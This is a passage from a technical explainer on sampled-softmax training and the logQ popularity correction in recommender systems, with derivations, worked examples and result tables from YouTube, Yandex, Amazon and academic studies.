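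The ratio is useful in itself for some recommenders because it favours items that suit a particular user over items that are popular with everyone. Using shopping logs from Alibaba, Cheng (2026) found in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* that moving log popularity out of the learned dot product removed 98.6% of the popularity component in the scores and slightly reduced held-out likelihood.

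The four responses from the previous section show how the ratio changes a whole distribution and how it relates to alignment. If we draw positives from $\pi^*$ and one negative for each from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, negative sampling drives $e^{s}$ to $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is 0.625, 1.25, 2.5 and 0.625 for A, B, C and D. A softmax over these scores gives C a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 under $\pi^*$. Multiplying $e^{s}$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ before normalising gives $\pi^*$ exactly.

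DPO's implicit reward includes this multiplication. The trained policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s}$, where $s$ is the log ratio inside the reward, so a loss that learns the ratio is the right one. (NCA, a later alignment method, applies the binary test to whole responses.) But the resulting policy is only correct if the negatives come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With uniform negatives, $e^{s}$ becomes proportional to $\pi^*$, and multiplying by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ counts the reference probabilities twice. After normalising, A gets a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.31, while C, the response with the highest reward, falls from 0.25 to 0.08.

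## YouTube's recommender: how the logQ correction works

Unlike most applications of word2vec, a recommender ranks items by their scores, so distorted scores change what users see. YouTube's engineers faced this problem in a system that picks from tens of millions of videos. In *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, Yi, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019) addressed it by applying the logQ correction to each video's score. In *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) list Google, Pinterest, ByteDance and Kuaishou among the companies that use the correction.

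### Two towers and a shared batch

Large recommenders first run a retrieval stage that cuts the catalogue down to hundreds or thousands of candidates, which a slower model then ranks. Retrieval commonly uses a *two-tower model*. One network turns what is known about the user into a vector, another does the same for the item, and the score $s(u,i)$ is the dot product of the two vectors. The item vectors don't depend on the user, so the system can compute them in advance and search for the ones that score highest for a given user.

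Training with a full softmax would mean repeatedly running the item network over the whole catalogue. Using *in-batch negatives* takes much less computation. Each user's negatives are the videos that the other users in the batch watched. For a batch of 1,000 logged views, the two networks encode 1,000 users and 1,000 videos. The dot products of every user with every video then give scores for 1,000 positives and 999,000 assumed negatives.

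A video enters the batch only if somebody watched it, so the proposal distribution $q$ matches each video's share of views. Suppose a hit accounts for 1% of all views and a niche video for 0.01%. In a batch of 1,000, the hit appears as a negative for a given user about ten times, while the niche video appears about once in ten batches. A full softmax pushes each item down in proportion to $e^{s(u,i)}$. With large uncorrected batches, the average push is instead proportional to $q(i)\,e^{s(u,i)}$, so at equal scores the hit is pushed down 100 times as hard as the niche video.

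*Examining the Bias of In-Batch Sampling in Similarity Learning with Two-Tower Models* (Liu, Lin and Lin, 2026) derives the exact bias for losses that treat each user–item pair separately, such as the logistic loss. In-batch sampling weights each negative pair in proportion to the user's number of positives times the item's number of positives, when all negative pairs should count equally. This product averages about 12,641 on a MovieLens dataset of film ratings and 115 on EUR-Lex, a collection of legal documents with subject labels. In experiments with small two-tower models, the extra weighting consistently lowered the precision of the top five results, more so on MovieLens. Dividing each negative's loss by the product, along with a factor for batch size, removed the bias.

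That exact repair does not work for softmax losses. Liu and colleagues exclude them, citing their own 2025 proof that sampled estimators of the softmax loss must be biased. The logQ correction therefore cannot make the loss unbiased, and its two derivations guarantee different things.

### Deriving the correction from the gradient

The method is older than two-tower models. *Quick Training of Probabilistic Neural Nets by Importance Sampling* (Bengio and Senécal, 2003) proposed it for language models, and *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Senécal and Bengio, 2003; journal version 2008) improved it. Yi and colleagues brought it to recommendation.

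The starting point is the gradient of the full softmax loss for a user $u$ who watched item $t$:

$$\nabla L = -\nabla s(u,t) + \sum_i p_\theta(i \mid u)\,\nabla s(u,i), \qquad p_\theta(i \mid u) = \frac{e^{s(u,i)}}{Z(u)}.$$

1. The sum is an average under $p_\theta$, so importance sampling can estimate it from $m$ items drawn from $q$, with importance weights $p_\theta(i \mid u)/q(i)$.
2. These weights contain the unknown $Z(u)$, which calls for the self-normalised estimator. With $w_i = e^{s(u,i)}/q(i)$, it gives

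$$\sum_i p_\theta(i \mid u)\,\nabla s(u,i) \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^m w_j\,\nabla s(u,j)}{\sum_{j=1}^m w_j}.$$

3. Since $e^{s}/q = e^{s - \log q}$, these normalised weights are a softmax over the scores $s - \log q$. The estimate is therefore the exact gradient of $\log \sum_j e^{s(u,j) - \log q(j)}$, and an ordinary sampled softmax produces it once each score has $\log q$ subtracted.

The loss that Yi and colleagues use also puts the positive in the denominator:

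$$L_{\log Q} = -\log \frac{e^{s(u,t) - \log q(t)}}{e^{s(u,t) - \log q(t)} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s(u,j) - \log q(j)}}.$$

The positive does not come from $q$, so the importance-sampling argument does not justify that extra term. Khrylchenko and colleagues at Yandex later revised the correction to address this problem.

This derivation shows only that the estimated gradient approaches the full one as $m$ grows. How large $m$ must be depends on how closely $q$ matches the model's distribution. Bengio and Senécal first used a fixed unigram proposal on the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of American English. Training ran 19 times faster than with the full softmax, but the number of samples needed to keep it stable grew roughly exponentially over the run because the network's distribution kept moving away from word frequencies.

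To choose the number of samples, they tracked the *effective sample size*,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

which estimates how many draws from the model's own distribution would give the same variance. Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4. If one of the four weights is ten times the others, it falls to 1.6. The program kept drawing words until the effective sample size passed a target, and computed the full sum if that took too many draws. In the later report, Senécal and Bengio also adjusted the proposal during training to follow the network. Their model then took 26 hours to match the test perplexity that the full softmax had reached in 113 days, and the number of samples grew only about linearly. (The hardware was a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and the network had 80 hidden units.) With in-batch negatives, neither remedy is available in the same form,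 because the batch determines both the proposal and the number of samples.

### Deriving it from a classification task

The second derivation gives a stronger guarantee and shows what a model learns from the uncorrected loss. *Don't recommend the obvious* (Pellegrini, Zhao and Murray, 2022) presents it for recommenders.

Put the item that user $u$ really watched into a list with $m$ items drawn independently from $q$, shuffle the list, and ask which item is the real one. If item $i_k$ is real, it came from the true distribution $p(\cdot \mid u)$ and the others came from $q$. Every position is equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

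$$P(k \text{ is real} \mid \text{list}) \;\propto\; p(i_k \mid u)\prod_{j \neq k} q(i_j) \;\propto\; \frac{p(i_k \mid u)}{q(i_k)}.$$

The second step divides by the product of $q$ over the whole list, which is the same for every $k$. A sampled softmax is a classifier for exactly this task. If $f(u,i)$ is the number it exponentiates for item $i$, the best possible classifier has

$$f(u,i) = \log \frac{p(i \mid u)}{q(i)} + \text{a constant for that user}.$$

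Without a correction, $f$ is the score $s$, so the model learns the log ratio as its score. When $q$ is popularity, this log ratio is the pointwise mutual information that word2vec learns. With the correction, $f = s - \log q$. The two $\log q$ terms cancel, and the model learns $\log p(i \mid u)$ plus a constant as its score. The constant changes neither the ranking nor the softmax probabilities.

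Suppose a particular user has a 2% chance of watching the hit and a 0.5% chance of watching the niche video. This user is twice as likely as the average viewer to watch the hit and 50 times as likely to watch the niche video.

| Loss | Hit's score | Niche video's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-batch, uncorrected | log 2 = 0.69 | log 50 = 3.91 | Niche video |
| In-batch, corrected | log 0.02 = −3.91 | log 0.005 = −5.30 | Hit |

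The correction reverses the ranking. As with word2vec, neither more data nor more negatives would change the uncorrected model's answer.

False negatives don't invalidate this argument either. The hit will often serve as a negative for users who would watch it, but the factor $q(i)$ already accounts for how often that happens. The derivation assumes, however, that the negatives are independent draws from a known $q$. Batches only approximate this because, for example, views from the same hour may arrive together.

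With the positive included in the list, the corrected loss is the *ranking* version of noise-contrastive estimation, which Ma and Collins prove is consistent for any fixed number of negatives, even one. For a given list, the expected loss is the cross-entropy between the true probabilities that each item is the positive and the model's probabilities, so it is smallest when the two match. If some setting of the parameters gives the true distribution, the probabilities match on every possible list, so that setting minimizes the expected loss on all of them.

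In the opening section's four-response example, training with one uniform negative drifted away from the correct answer because only the negative was weighted. If the positive gets the same correction, the two corrections cancel under uniform sampling. At $\pi^*$, B's average gradient is then $-0.125$ from the times it is the positive and $+0.125$ from the times it is the negative, so training stays there. The gradient is still biased, because B's upward push when it is the positive averages 0.332, compared with 0.625 under the full softmax. In this example, the bias slows learning but doesn't move the minimiser.

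Ma and Collins also give an example in which a binary test, as in word2vec or the original noise-contrastive estimation, learns the wrong odds. The example has two contexts and two words, and the model's normalising sum is 4 in one context and 6 in the other. In the first context the true odds are 1 to 3, but the binary version converges to 3 to 7, however many negatives it uses, because it has only one constant for both contexts. The ranking version recovers the right odds.

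Using few negatives still reduces accuracy when data are limited. For large datasets, Ma and Collins bound the extra mean squared error, relative to exact maximum likelihood, by a constant times $1/\sqrt{m}$ once $m$ is large enough. On the Penn Treebank, a small recurrent network trained with the ranking loss had a perplexity of 113.8 with 200 negatives and 110.6 with 1,600, while exact training gave 111.5. These are 2018 results on a small corpus, but they suggest that the reduction in accuracy can be modest with a few hundred negatives.

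The condition that the model can represent the true probabilities matters more for recommenders, because a dot product of two vectors with a few hundred entries each cannot match every user's probabilities over millions of videos. The choice of $q$ and $m$ therefore affects which items the model fits well, as it did in Mnih and Teh's small language model.

### Estimating popularity from a stream

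The correction requires an estimate of $q(i)$. YouTube trains on a continuous stream of views in which new videos appear and popularity changes, so a fixed table of counts would soon be out of date. Yi and colleagues instead estimate the average number of training steps between appearances of a video. If a video appears once every 50 batches, $q(i)$, its probability of being in a batch, is $1/50$.

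A hash function $h$ assigns each video a slot in two arrays. $A$ stores the last step at which the video appeared, and $B$ stores the current estimate of the gap. When video $y$ appears at step $t$, the update is

$$B[h(y)] \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,B[h(y)] + \alpha\,\big(t - A[h(y)]\big), \qquad A[h(y)] \leftarrow t,$$

and the estimated sampling probability is $\hat q(y) = 1/B[h(y)]$. The first formula is a step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\alpha$, on half the squared difference between the stored gap and the one just observed.

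Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and a video that appeared every 50 batches goes viral and now appears every 10. The estimate falls to 46 after one appearance, to about 24 after ten and to about 12 after thirty. A larger $\alpha$ would catch up faster but be noisier. If the video appears at random with probability 0.02 per batch, the gaps have a standard deviation of almost 50, and the running estimate has a standard deviation of about 11. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 reduces the estimate's standard deviation to 3.5 but makes it adapt about ten times more slowly.

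Errors in $\hat q$ go straight into the scores. Repeating the classification argument with $\hat q$ in the loss and $q$ in the sampler gives

$$s(u,i) = \log p(i \mid u) + \log \frac{\hat q(i)}{q(i)} + \text{constant}.$$

In the viral example, the estimated frequency is at first five times too low, so the video's target score is too low by $\log 5 = 1.6$, just when many people want the video. An error that is the same for every item does no harm, so it doesn't matter that $\hat q$ estimates the chance of appearing anywhere in a batch, which for rare videos is roughly the batch size times the chance of a single draw.

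Two videos can also share a slot, which makes the gap look shorter and both videos look more popular than they are. Yi and colleagues reduce this error by using several hash functions and keeping the largest gap. Yandex's production system instead estimates popularity with a count-min sketch, which stores approximate counts in limited memory.

Yi and colleagues showed that the correction helped in offline tests on two real-world datasets, then built it into Neural Deep Retrieval, a retrieval system for YouTube. The system improved recommendation quality in live A/B tests. More recently, Khrylchenko and colleagues measured the correction's effect on a music streaming service with over 300 billion interactions in a year. The correction raised the share of a user's next-day tracks that were among the first 1,000 retrieved from 31.3% to 43.1% for listening, and from 29.9% to 40.4% for other signs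 of engagement. Among the first ten tracks, the gain for listening was much smaller, from 6.8% to 7.6%.

### Mixed negative sampling

The correction can reweight only the negatives that appear in a batch. An app or video with almost no interactions hardly ever appears, so training does little to correct its score, and the model may recommend it to the wrong people. When it does appear, its weight of $1/q$ is very large.

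Ji Yang and colleagues addressed this in *Mixed Negative Sampling for Learning Two-tower Neural Networks in Recommendations* (2020), with tests on Google Play, Google's app store. They add a second set of negatives, drawn uniformly from the catalogue, to those in the batch. The blogger happystrongcoder, in *Two tower candidate retriever II*, considers this mixture the paper's real contribution and notes its practical appeal: engineers can't control which items a batch of logged data contains, but they can control the added sample. With $m_1$ in-batch and $m_2$ uniform negatives over $n$ items, the proposal becomes

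$$q_{\text{mix}}(i) = \frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,q(i) + \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}.$$

In a catalogue of 10 million items, an item that receives a billionth of all interactions would appear about once in 120,000 batches of 8,192 in-batch negatives. Adding 8,192 negatives sampled uniformly from the catalogue makes it appear about once in 1,200 batches and reduces its importance weight by a factor of 50. Popular items keep at least half their former sampling probability, so the batch still contains plenty of hard negatives.

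Khrylchenko and colleagues compared these choices on two public datasets. They used SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next item from a user's history, with 256 negatives per positive. They trained it on earlier interactions and tested it on later ones. The figures are the share of test interactions in which the true next item ranked in the top 20 of the whole catalogue.

| Negatives | MovieLens, uncorrected | MovieLens, corrected | Steam, uncorrected | Steam, corrected |
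|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-batch | 24.8% | 27.6% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Half in-batch, half uniform | 25.1% | 28.0% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| Uniform | 26.1% | not needed | 17.7% | not needed |
| Full softmax | 26.4% | not needed | 16.9% | not needed |

The correction helped in every pairing. Mixing helped most on Steam, a video-game store, when there was no correction. This is expected from the ratio, because $q_{\text{mix}}$ is always at least half the uniform probability, which limits how much the uncorrected loss can favour rare games. After the correction, mixing added very little.

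Corrected in-batch negatives still did worse than uniform ones on Steam, and better than the full softmax on MovieLens, so getting closer to the full softmax isn't the only thing that matters. The correction in the mixed runs was also slightly wrong, because Khrylchenko and colleagues subtracted the log of plain popularity although half the negatives were uniform. By the formula for errors in $\hat q$, this favours popular items. It multiplies the predicted probability by almost 2 for an item far more popular than average, and by 0.18 for one with a tenth of the average popularity.

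### When a recommender wants the ratio

Everything so far assumes that the score should be $\log p(i \mid u)$. Pellegrini and colleagues at Amazon argue that the ratio $p(i \mid u)/p(i)$ is often better for personalised recommendations. In a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings, *Toy Story* is about 60,000 times as popular as a film in the tail. If a user is no more likely than anyone else to watch *Toy Story*, recommending it adds little, even though it may be one of the films they are most likely to watch.

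They changed two transformer recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec, to learn the ratio. For SASRec they only had to draw negatives by popularity instead of uniformly. For BERT4Rec they tried sampled negatives and also an *embedded prior*, which adds a separate log-popularity term during training and drops it when ranking. The test hid each user's next film among 100 others drawn by popularity and counted how often the model placed it in the top ten.

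| Model and dataset | Learns the probability | Learns the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec, 1 million ratings | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| SASRec, 20 million ratings | 71.9% | 76.9% |
| BERT4Rec, 1 million ratings | 66.4% | 70.8% |
| BERT4Rec, 20 million ratings | 72.0% | 80.2% |

The BERT4Rec ratio figures are for sampled negatives. The recommendations also shifted toward less popular films. On the smaller dataset, which has 3,416 films, BERT4Rec's top ten had an average popularity rank of 528 when it learned probabilities and 1,082 when it learned the ratio.

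These gains don't show that viewers prefer such recommendations. Pellegrini and colleagues show that the ratio is by construction the best possible score for this test, because the test is the classification task with $q$ set to popularity. Khrylchenko and colleagues also trained SASRec on MovieLens, but they ranked the true film against the whole catalogue, which rewards $p(i \mid u)$, and the corrected loss did better. Pellegrini and colleagues say that only online experiments can settle which metric suits a given service, but they report none.

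The ratio can also overrate rare items, just as it overrates rare words, and Pellegrini and colleagues warn that users may see recommendations that look irrelevant or strange. Estimating the two probabilities separately and then dividing them barely improved their results. Training with few negatives also hurt more as the test got harder. With BERT4Rec on the smaller dataset, one sampled negative scored 64.1% and the embedded prior 68.5% when there were 100 competing films (drawn with replacement this time). With 1,000 competing films, the scores were 19.2% and 31.6%.

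Cheng offers a way to reconcile the two camps by separating correcting a proposal from choosing a target. Someone who samples only because the full softmax takes too much compute has a fixed target, $p(i \mid u)$, and needs the correction. Picking popularity as the noise distribution in order to learn the ratio changes the target on purpose, which is legitimate as long as the practitioner says so and knows how to recover the probability by adding $\log q$ back. The mistake is to change the target without noticing, as happens with uncorrected in-batch negatives.

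Cheng's experiment on Alibaba's shopping logs keeps both quantities available. It uses 459,105 training views of 20,000 items by 1,413 users, and a full softmax to avoid sampling. One model learns a single score. The other has log popularity as a separate term, so its dot product learns the ratio. This separation removed nearly all of the popularity component from the dot product but raised the held-out loss by 0.55%. For ranking, Cheng added recent popularity back to the second model's scores. Its recall in the top 50 was then 36.6%, against 36.2% for the ordinary model, a difference within the margin of error. NDCG, which gives more credit for placing the right items near the top, rose from 0.187 to 0.213. But the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top 50 fell from 98% to 73%. Keeping popularity as a separate term lets engineers choose its weight.

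Pellegrini and colleagues suggest a similar adjustable correction, ranking by $p(i \mid u)/q(i)^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 (they call the exponent $\beta$). In the earlier example, the hit ranks first when $\gamma$ is below 0.30, and the niche video ranks first when it is above 0.30. Neither $\gamma = 0$ nor $\gamma = 1$ gives a ranking by preference alone. As Cheng points out, an item's popularity in the logs reflects where it appeared on the page and how often earlier recommenders showed it, as well as how much people like it. A perfectly corrected model still learns what users chose under those conditions.

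## Yandex's revised correction: how much bias and variance remain with few negatives

The standard logQ correction treats the positive as if the sampler had drawn it, but the positive always appears in its own denominator, regardless of its popularity. Khrylchenko and colleagues derived a loss without this inconsistency.

### What the inconsistency does to a training step

Take a user $u$ who watched item $t$, and write $p_t$ for the probability $p_\theta(t \mid u)$ that the model gives to the positive. The gradient of the full softmax contains a sum over all items. If we take the positive's own term out of that sum, the probabilities of the remaining items add up to $1 - p_t$, and the gradient becomes

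$$\nabla L = (1 - p_t)\Big[-\nabla s(u,t) + \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p_\theta,\, i \neq t}[\nabla s(u,i)]\Big].$$

The term in brackets raises the positive's score and lowers the other items' scores. The factor in front shrinks the step as the model assigns the positive a higher probability.

The standard correction has a gradient of the same shape. Its bracket contains a weighted average over the sampled negatives, and its factor is $1 - v$, where

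$$v = \frac{e^{s(u,t)}/q(t)}{e^{s(u,t)}/q(t) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s(u,j)}/q(j)} \approx \frac{p_t}{p_t + m\,q(t)\,(1 - p_t)}.$$

The approximation assumes many negatives and a sampler that skips the positive, as in Yandex's experiments. Under it, $v$ equals $p_t$ only if $m\,q(t) = 1$, which means that the item would turn up once on average among $m$ draws. For any other item the step has the wrong size. The hit and the niche video from the previous section, with 1% and 0.01% of all views, show by how much when there are 1,000 negatives:

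| Model's probability for the positive | Factor in the full softmax | Standard correction, hit | Standard correction, niche video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Steps are too large for popular positives and too small for rare ones. The error is modest until the model predicts the positive well, and then it becomes severe.

### Deriving the revised loss

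Khrylchenko and colleagues start from the factored gradient and estimate its two parts separately.

1. They draw negatives from $q'$, which is $q$ with the positive removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. In practice they sample from $q$ and discard the positive if it turns up.
2. Self-normalised importance sampling with weights $e^{s(u,j)}/q'(j)$ estimates the average inside the bracket.
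3. The same negatives also give an estimate of the positive's probability:

$$\hat p_t = \frac{e^{s(u,t)}}{e^{s(u,t)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s(u,j)}/q'(j)}.$$

The loss with this gradient is

$$L_{\text{rev}} = -(1 - \hat p_t)\,\log \frac{e^{s(u,t)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s(u,j) - \log q'(j)}},$$

where training treats the weight $1 - \hat p_t$ as a constant and sends no gradient through it. The positive no longer appears in the denominator. The weight is the model's estimated chance of picking some other item, so it measures how likely the model is to misclassify the positive.

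Training would not converge without the weight. Suppose there are only two items and users choose the first four times out of five. With the positive gone from the denominator, the loss is the difference between the two scores. Each choice of the first item widens the gap by a fixed amount and each choice of the second narrows it by the same amount, so the gap grows forever. The weight prevents this by shrinking the steps on positives the model already gets right.

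Because the loss and the weight share the same negatives, the revised loss turns out to be an old one in a new form. Multiplying the weight into the bracket gives

$$-(1 - \hat p_t)\,\nabla s(u,t) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{e^{s(u,j)}/(m\,q'(j))}{e^{s(u,t)} + \sum_{l=1}^{m} e^{s(u,l)}/(m\,q'(l))}\,\nabla s(u,j),$$

which is exactly the gradient of

$$-s(u,t) + \log\Big(e^{s(u,t)} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{e^{s(u,j)}}{m\,q'(j)}\Big).$$

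This is Rendle's sampled softmax, which corrects the negatives but not the positive, combined with a sampler that skips the positive. Khrylchenko and colleagues mention a variant by Ji Yang and colleagues that also leaves the positive uncorrected, and say they know of no principled explanation for it. The algebra suggests one, since the variant lacks only the division by $m$ and a sampler that skips the positive, and with both it has the same gradient as the revised loss.

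Khrylchenko and colleagues prove that the revised gradient approaches the full softmax gradient as the number of negatives grows. They prove the same for the standard correction, provided the sampler can also draw the positive. The two corrections therefore differ only when the number of negatives is limited.

### Tests on public data and on a music service

The public tests used the SASRec set-up from the previous section, on MovieLens-1M and Steam. One test hid the most recent interactions of all users, as before, and the other hid each user's last item, which is less like how a deployed system works. The figures are again the share of hidden items ranked in the top 20, averaged over five runs.

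| Dataset and test | Negatives | Standard | Revised | Full softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, last item | In-batch | 38.9% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| MovieLens, last item | Mixed | 38.9% | 39.4% | 39.1% |
| MovieLens, most recent | In-batch | 27.6% | 27.7% | 26.4% |
| MovieLens, most recent | Mixed | 28.0% | 27.9% | 26.4% |
| Steam, last item | In-batch | 17.0% | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| Steam, last item | Mixed | 16.9% | 17.3% | 18.6% |
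| Steam, most recent | In-batch | 14.8% | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| Steam, most recent | Mixed | 14.9% | 16.1% | 16.9% |

The revision scored higher in six of the eight comparisons and about 0.1 points lower in the other two. On NDCG, it scored higher in five and lower in three. Only the gains on recent Steam interactions exceed one point, and the averages have no measure of spread, so most of the other differences could be noise.

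The full softmax, which both corrections are meant to approximate, ranked first only on Steam's last-item test. On MovieLens's last-item test, a binary loss with many negatives and a modified sigmoid for positives had the highest recall, 39.49%, compared with 39.47% for the revised correction. The full softmax may fall short partly because users' choices in the training period differ from their later ones.

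For the production test, Khrylchenko and colleagues trained the music service's model with 8,192 uniform negatives and 8,192 distinct in-batch negatives. The index held the two million most popular items plus every item users engaged with on the test day.

| Share of next-day items retrieved | Uncorrected | Standard | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, first 10 | 0.0679 | 0.0756 | 0.0700 |
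| Consumption, first 100 | 0.0866 | 0.1140 | 0.1157 |
| Consumption, first 1,000 | 0.3133 | 0.4308 | 0.4616 |
| Engagement, first 10 | 0.0280 | 0.0304 | 0.0279 |
| Engagement, first 100 | 0.0990 | 0.1211 | 0.1222 |
| Engagement, first 1,000 | 0.2992 | 0.4036 | 0.4345 |

Among the first 1,000 items, the revision scores about three points higher than the standard correction. Among the first ten, it loses most of the standard correction's gain for consumption and all of it for engagement. Khrylchenko and colleagues care mainly about the longer list, because a second model reranks it, and they do not explain the result at ten. Step sizes may explain it, because the revision takes larger steps than the standard correction on rare positives and smaller ones on popular positives, which should help with the long tail of a list more than with its top. For a system that shows users the first ten results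 directly, the standard correction looks better on these figures.

### Two items, one negative

Rendle is right that sampled softmax with a fixed number of negatives converges to a different solution from full softmax. The previous section's classification argument, that even one negative is enough to reach the true probabilities, also holds because it concerns a loss that treats the positive differently.

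Suppose users choose item 1 over item 2 with odds of 4 to 1. We draw one negative uniformly from both items, so $q = 1/2$. Half the time the negative is the same item as the positive, and the model learns nothing from that step. Let $r = e^{s_1 - s_2}$ be the model's odds for item 1.

Rendle's loss corrects only the negative, whose term it multiplies by $1/q = 2$. When item 1 is the positive, the loss is $-\log \frac{r}{r+2}$, and its derivative with respect to $\log r$ is $-\frac{2}{r+2}$. When item 2 is the positive, the loss is $-\log\frac{1}{1+2r}$, with derivative $\frac{2r}{1+2r}$. Item 1 is the positive four times as often, so training stops when

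$$4 \cdot \frac{2}{r+2} = \frac{2r}{1+2r}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r^2 - 6r - 4 = 0,$$

which gives $r = 3 + \sqrt{13} \approx 6.6$.

The standard correction also multiplies the positive's term by 2, so the two factors cancel. The condition becomes $4/(r+1) = r/(r+1)$, which gives the correct value, $r = 4$.

Rendle's formula for the one-negative case helps explain the overshoot. His loss is a logistic loss on $s_i - s_j + \log q(j)$, where $i$ is the positive. Here $\log q(j) = -0.69$, which in effect subtracts 0.69 from the score of whichever item is the positive. Item 1 is the positive four times out of five, so raising its score further to compensate reduces the average loss.

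The result also depends on whether the sampler can draw the positive. If it can't, the only possible negative has probability 1, so Rendle's loss and the revised loss both equal the full softmax and give the correct odds of 4. If it can, adding negatives does not fix Rendle's loss. As $m$ grows, the sampled terms add up to all of $Z$, which already includes the positive, and the loss then adds the positive again. This lowers the odds to about 2.9. Rendle's statement that the bias disappears with unlimited negatives therefore holds only if the sampler excludes the positive.

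Two items are too few to show how the revised loss behaves in general, because the only possible negative leaves nothing to chance. The four responses from the opening section do show it, because the loss that drifted away from $\pi^*$ there was the revised loss with one uniform negative. Following the drift until the average gradient is zero gives these probabilities:

| Response | True probability | Standard correction, one negative | Revised correction, one negative |
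|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.318 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.446 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.210 |
| D | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.026 |

With few negatives, only the standard correction of the two has the right minimiser, although the revised one gives step sizes closer to those of the full softmax. Blanc and Rendle's theorem on unbiased gradients does not establish where training stops. Rendle's conclusion about where it stops holds for the loss he analyses, but it does not follow from gradient bias alone.

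Two things help explain why the revised loss does better in production despite having the wrong minimiser. First, the distortion is small with many negatives. When B is the positive, the revised loss overestimates B's probability of 0.375 by 0.054 on average with one negative, by about 0.004 with ten and by about 0.0004 with a hundred. Yandex's system used 16,384. Second, having the right minimiser matters less in a two-tower model. Such a model can't match the true probabilities exactly, so the step sizes help determine which items it fits well.

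The standard correction's guarantee also assumes that negatives are independent draws from $q$, and Yandex's training breaks that assumption in two ways. It removes duplicates from the in-batch pool before sampling, so popular items appear among the negatives less often than they would in proportion to their frequency. It also removes the positive from the negatives, which happens mostly when the positive is popular. Both changes make popular items' scores too high under the standard correction. Neither would matter with uniform sampling, because each would affect all items equally.

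### How bias and variance scale

The size of these errors depends on the proposal as well as on $m$. Pu and colleagues derive approximate formulas for both by studying the estimate of the normalising sum,

$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{e^{s_j}}{q_j}.$$

Its average is the true $Z$. Since $e^{s_j} = Z\,p_j$, each term is $Z$ times an importance weight $p_j/q_j$, and the variance of $\hat Z$ is $Z^2 \chi^2/m$, where

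$$\chi^2(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i} = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i} - 1$$

is the *chi-squared divergence* between the model's distribution and the proposal. It is zero when the two match. (The $\kappa$ in the opening section's bounds on importance sampling is $1 + \chi^2$.)

The loss contains $\log \hat Z$, so the next step is to expand the logarithm around $Z$:

$$\log \hat Z \approx \log Z + \frac{\hat Z - Z}{Z} - \frac{(\hat Z - Z)^2}{2Z^2}.$$

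The middle term averages to zero and the last one to $-\chi^2/2m$. Hence

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{\chi^2(p \,\|\, q)}{2m}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\chi^2(p \,\|\, q)}{m}.$$

For the four responses with a uniform proposal, $\chi^2 = 0.219$, so ten negatives give a bias of $-0.011$ and a variance of $0.022$. If the proposal drew C only one time in a thousand, $\chi^2$ would be about 62, and reducing the bias to $-0.1$ would take about 300 negatives. The expansion is inaccurate when $\chi^2/m$ is large. Even for the uniform proposal, it gives a bias of $-0.109$ with a single negative, while the exact bias is $-0.189$.

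"Bias" here means the gap between the average sampled loss and the full loss at fixed scores, not the gradient bias or an error in the minimiser. The sum in the formula includes no separate term for the positive. A constant gap would not affect training, but this one changes with the scores because $\chi^2$ does. Minimising the sampled loss amounts to minimising the full loss minus $\chi^2/2m$, so training favours moving the model's distribution away from the proposal. The examples above moved in the same direction. With uniform negatives, odds of 4 became 6.6, and the revised correction raised the probability of the most probable response and lowered that of the least probable one.

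Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) shows how these meanings of bias differ. Its minimiser is correct, but Pu and colleagues assign it a bias that does not vanish with more negatives, because its binary loss has a different value from the softmax loss.

Rendle describes two samplers that aim to reduce $\chi^2$ by bringing the proposal closer to the model's distribution. A kernel sampler replaces $e^{s}$ with a dot product of longer vectors. The sum over all items then reduces to one vector that the system can compute in advance, and each draw takes time logarithmic in the catalogue size. A two-pass sampler draws 1% to 10% of the catalogue by popularity, scores those items and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Neither sampler matches the softmax exactly, and *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Inverted Multi-Index* reports significant deviations in the kernel approximations.

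Another idea is to keep a running estimate of $Z$ across training steps instead of estimating it anew from each sample. Pu and colleagues consider this infeasible at scale, because $Z$ differs for every user and changes as the model learns. They regard finding a good small-sample estimator of the softmax's normalising sum as an open problem.

### From 5 to 100 negatives

Pu and colleagues tested the effect of $m$ with uniform negatives on three datasets: MovieLens-1M (3,307 films after filtering), Gowalla (40,981 places where users checked in) and Amazon Electronics (63,001 products). They trained SASRec and matrix factorization, which learns one vector per user and one per item. The figures are NDCG in the top 20 for the corrected sampled softmax.

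| Model and dataset | 5 negatives | 10 | 50 | 100 | Full softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, MovieLens | 0.2504 | 0.2554 | 0.2630 | 0.2644 | 0.2661 |
| Matrix factorization, Gowalla | 0.0611 | 0.0675 | 0.0806 | 0.0848 | 0.0953 |
| Matrix factorization, Electronics | 0.0235 | 0.0237 | 0.0245 | 0.0246 | 0.0235 |
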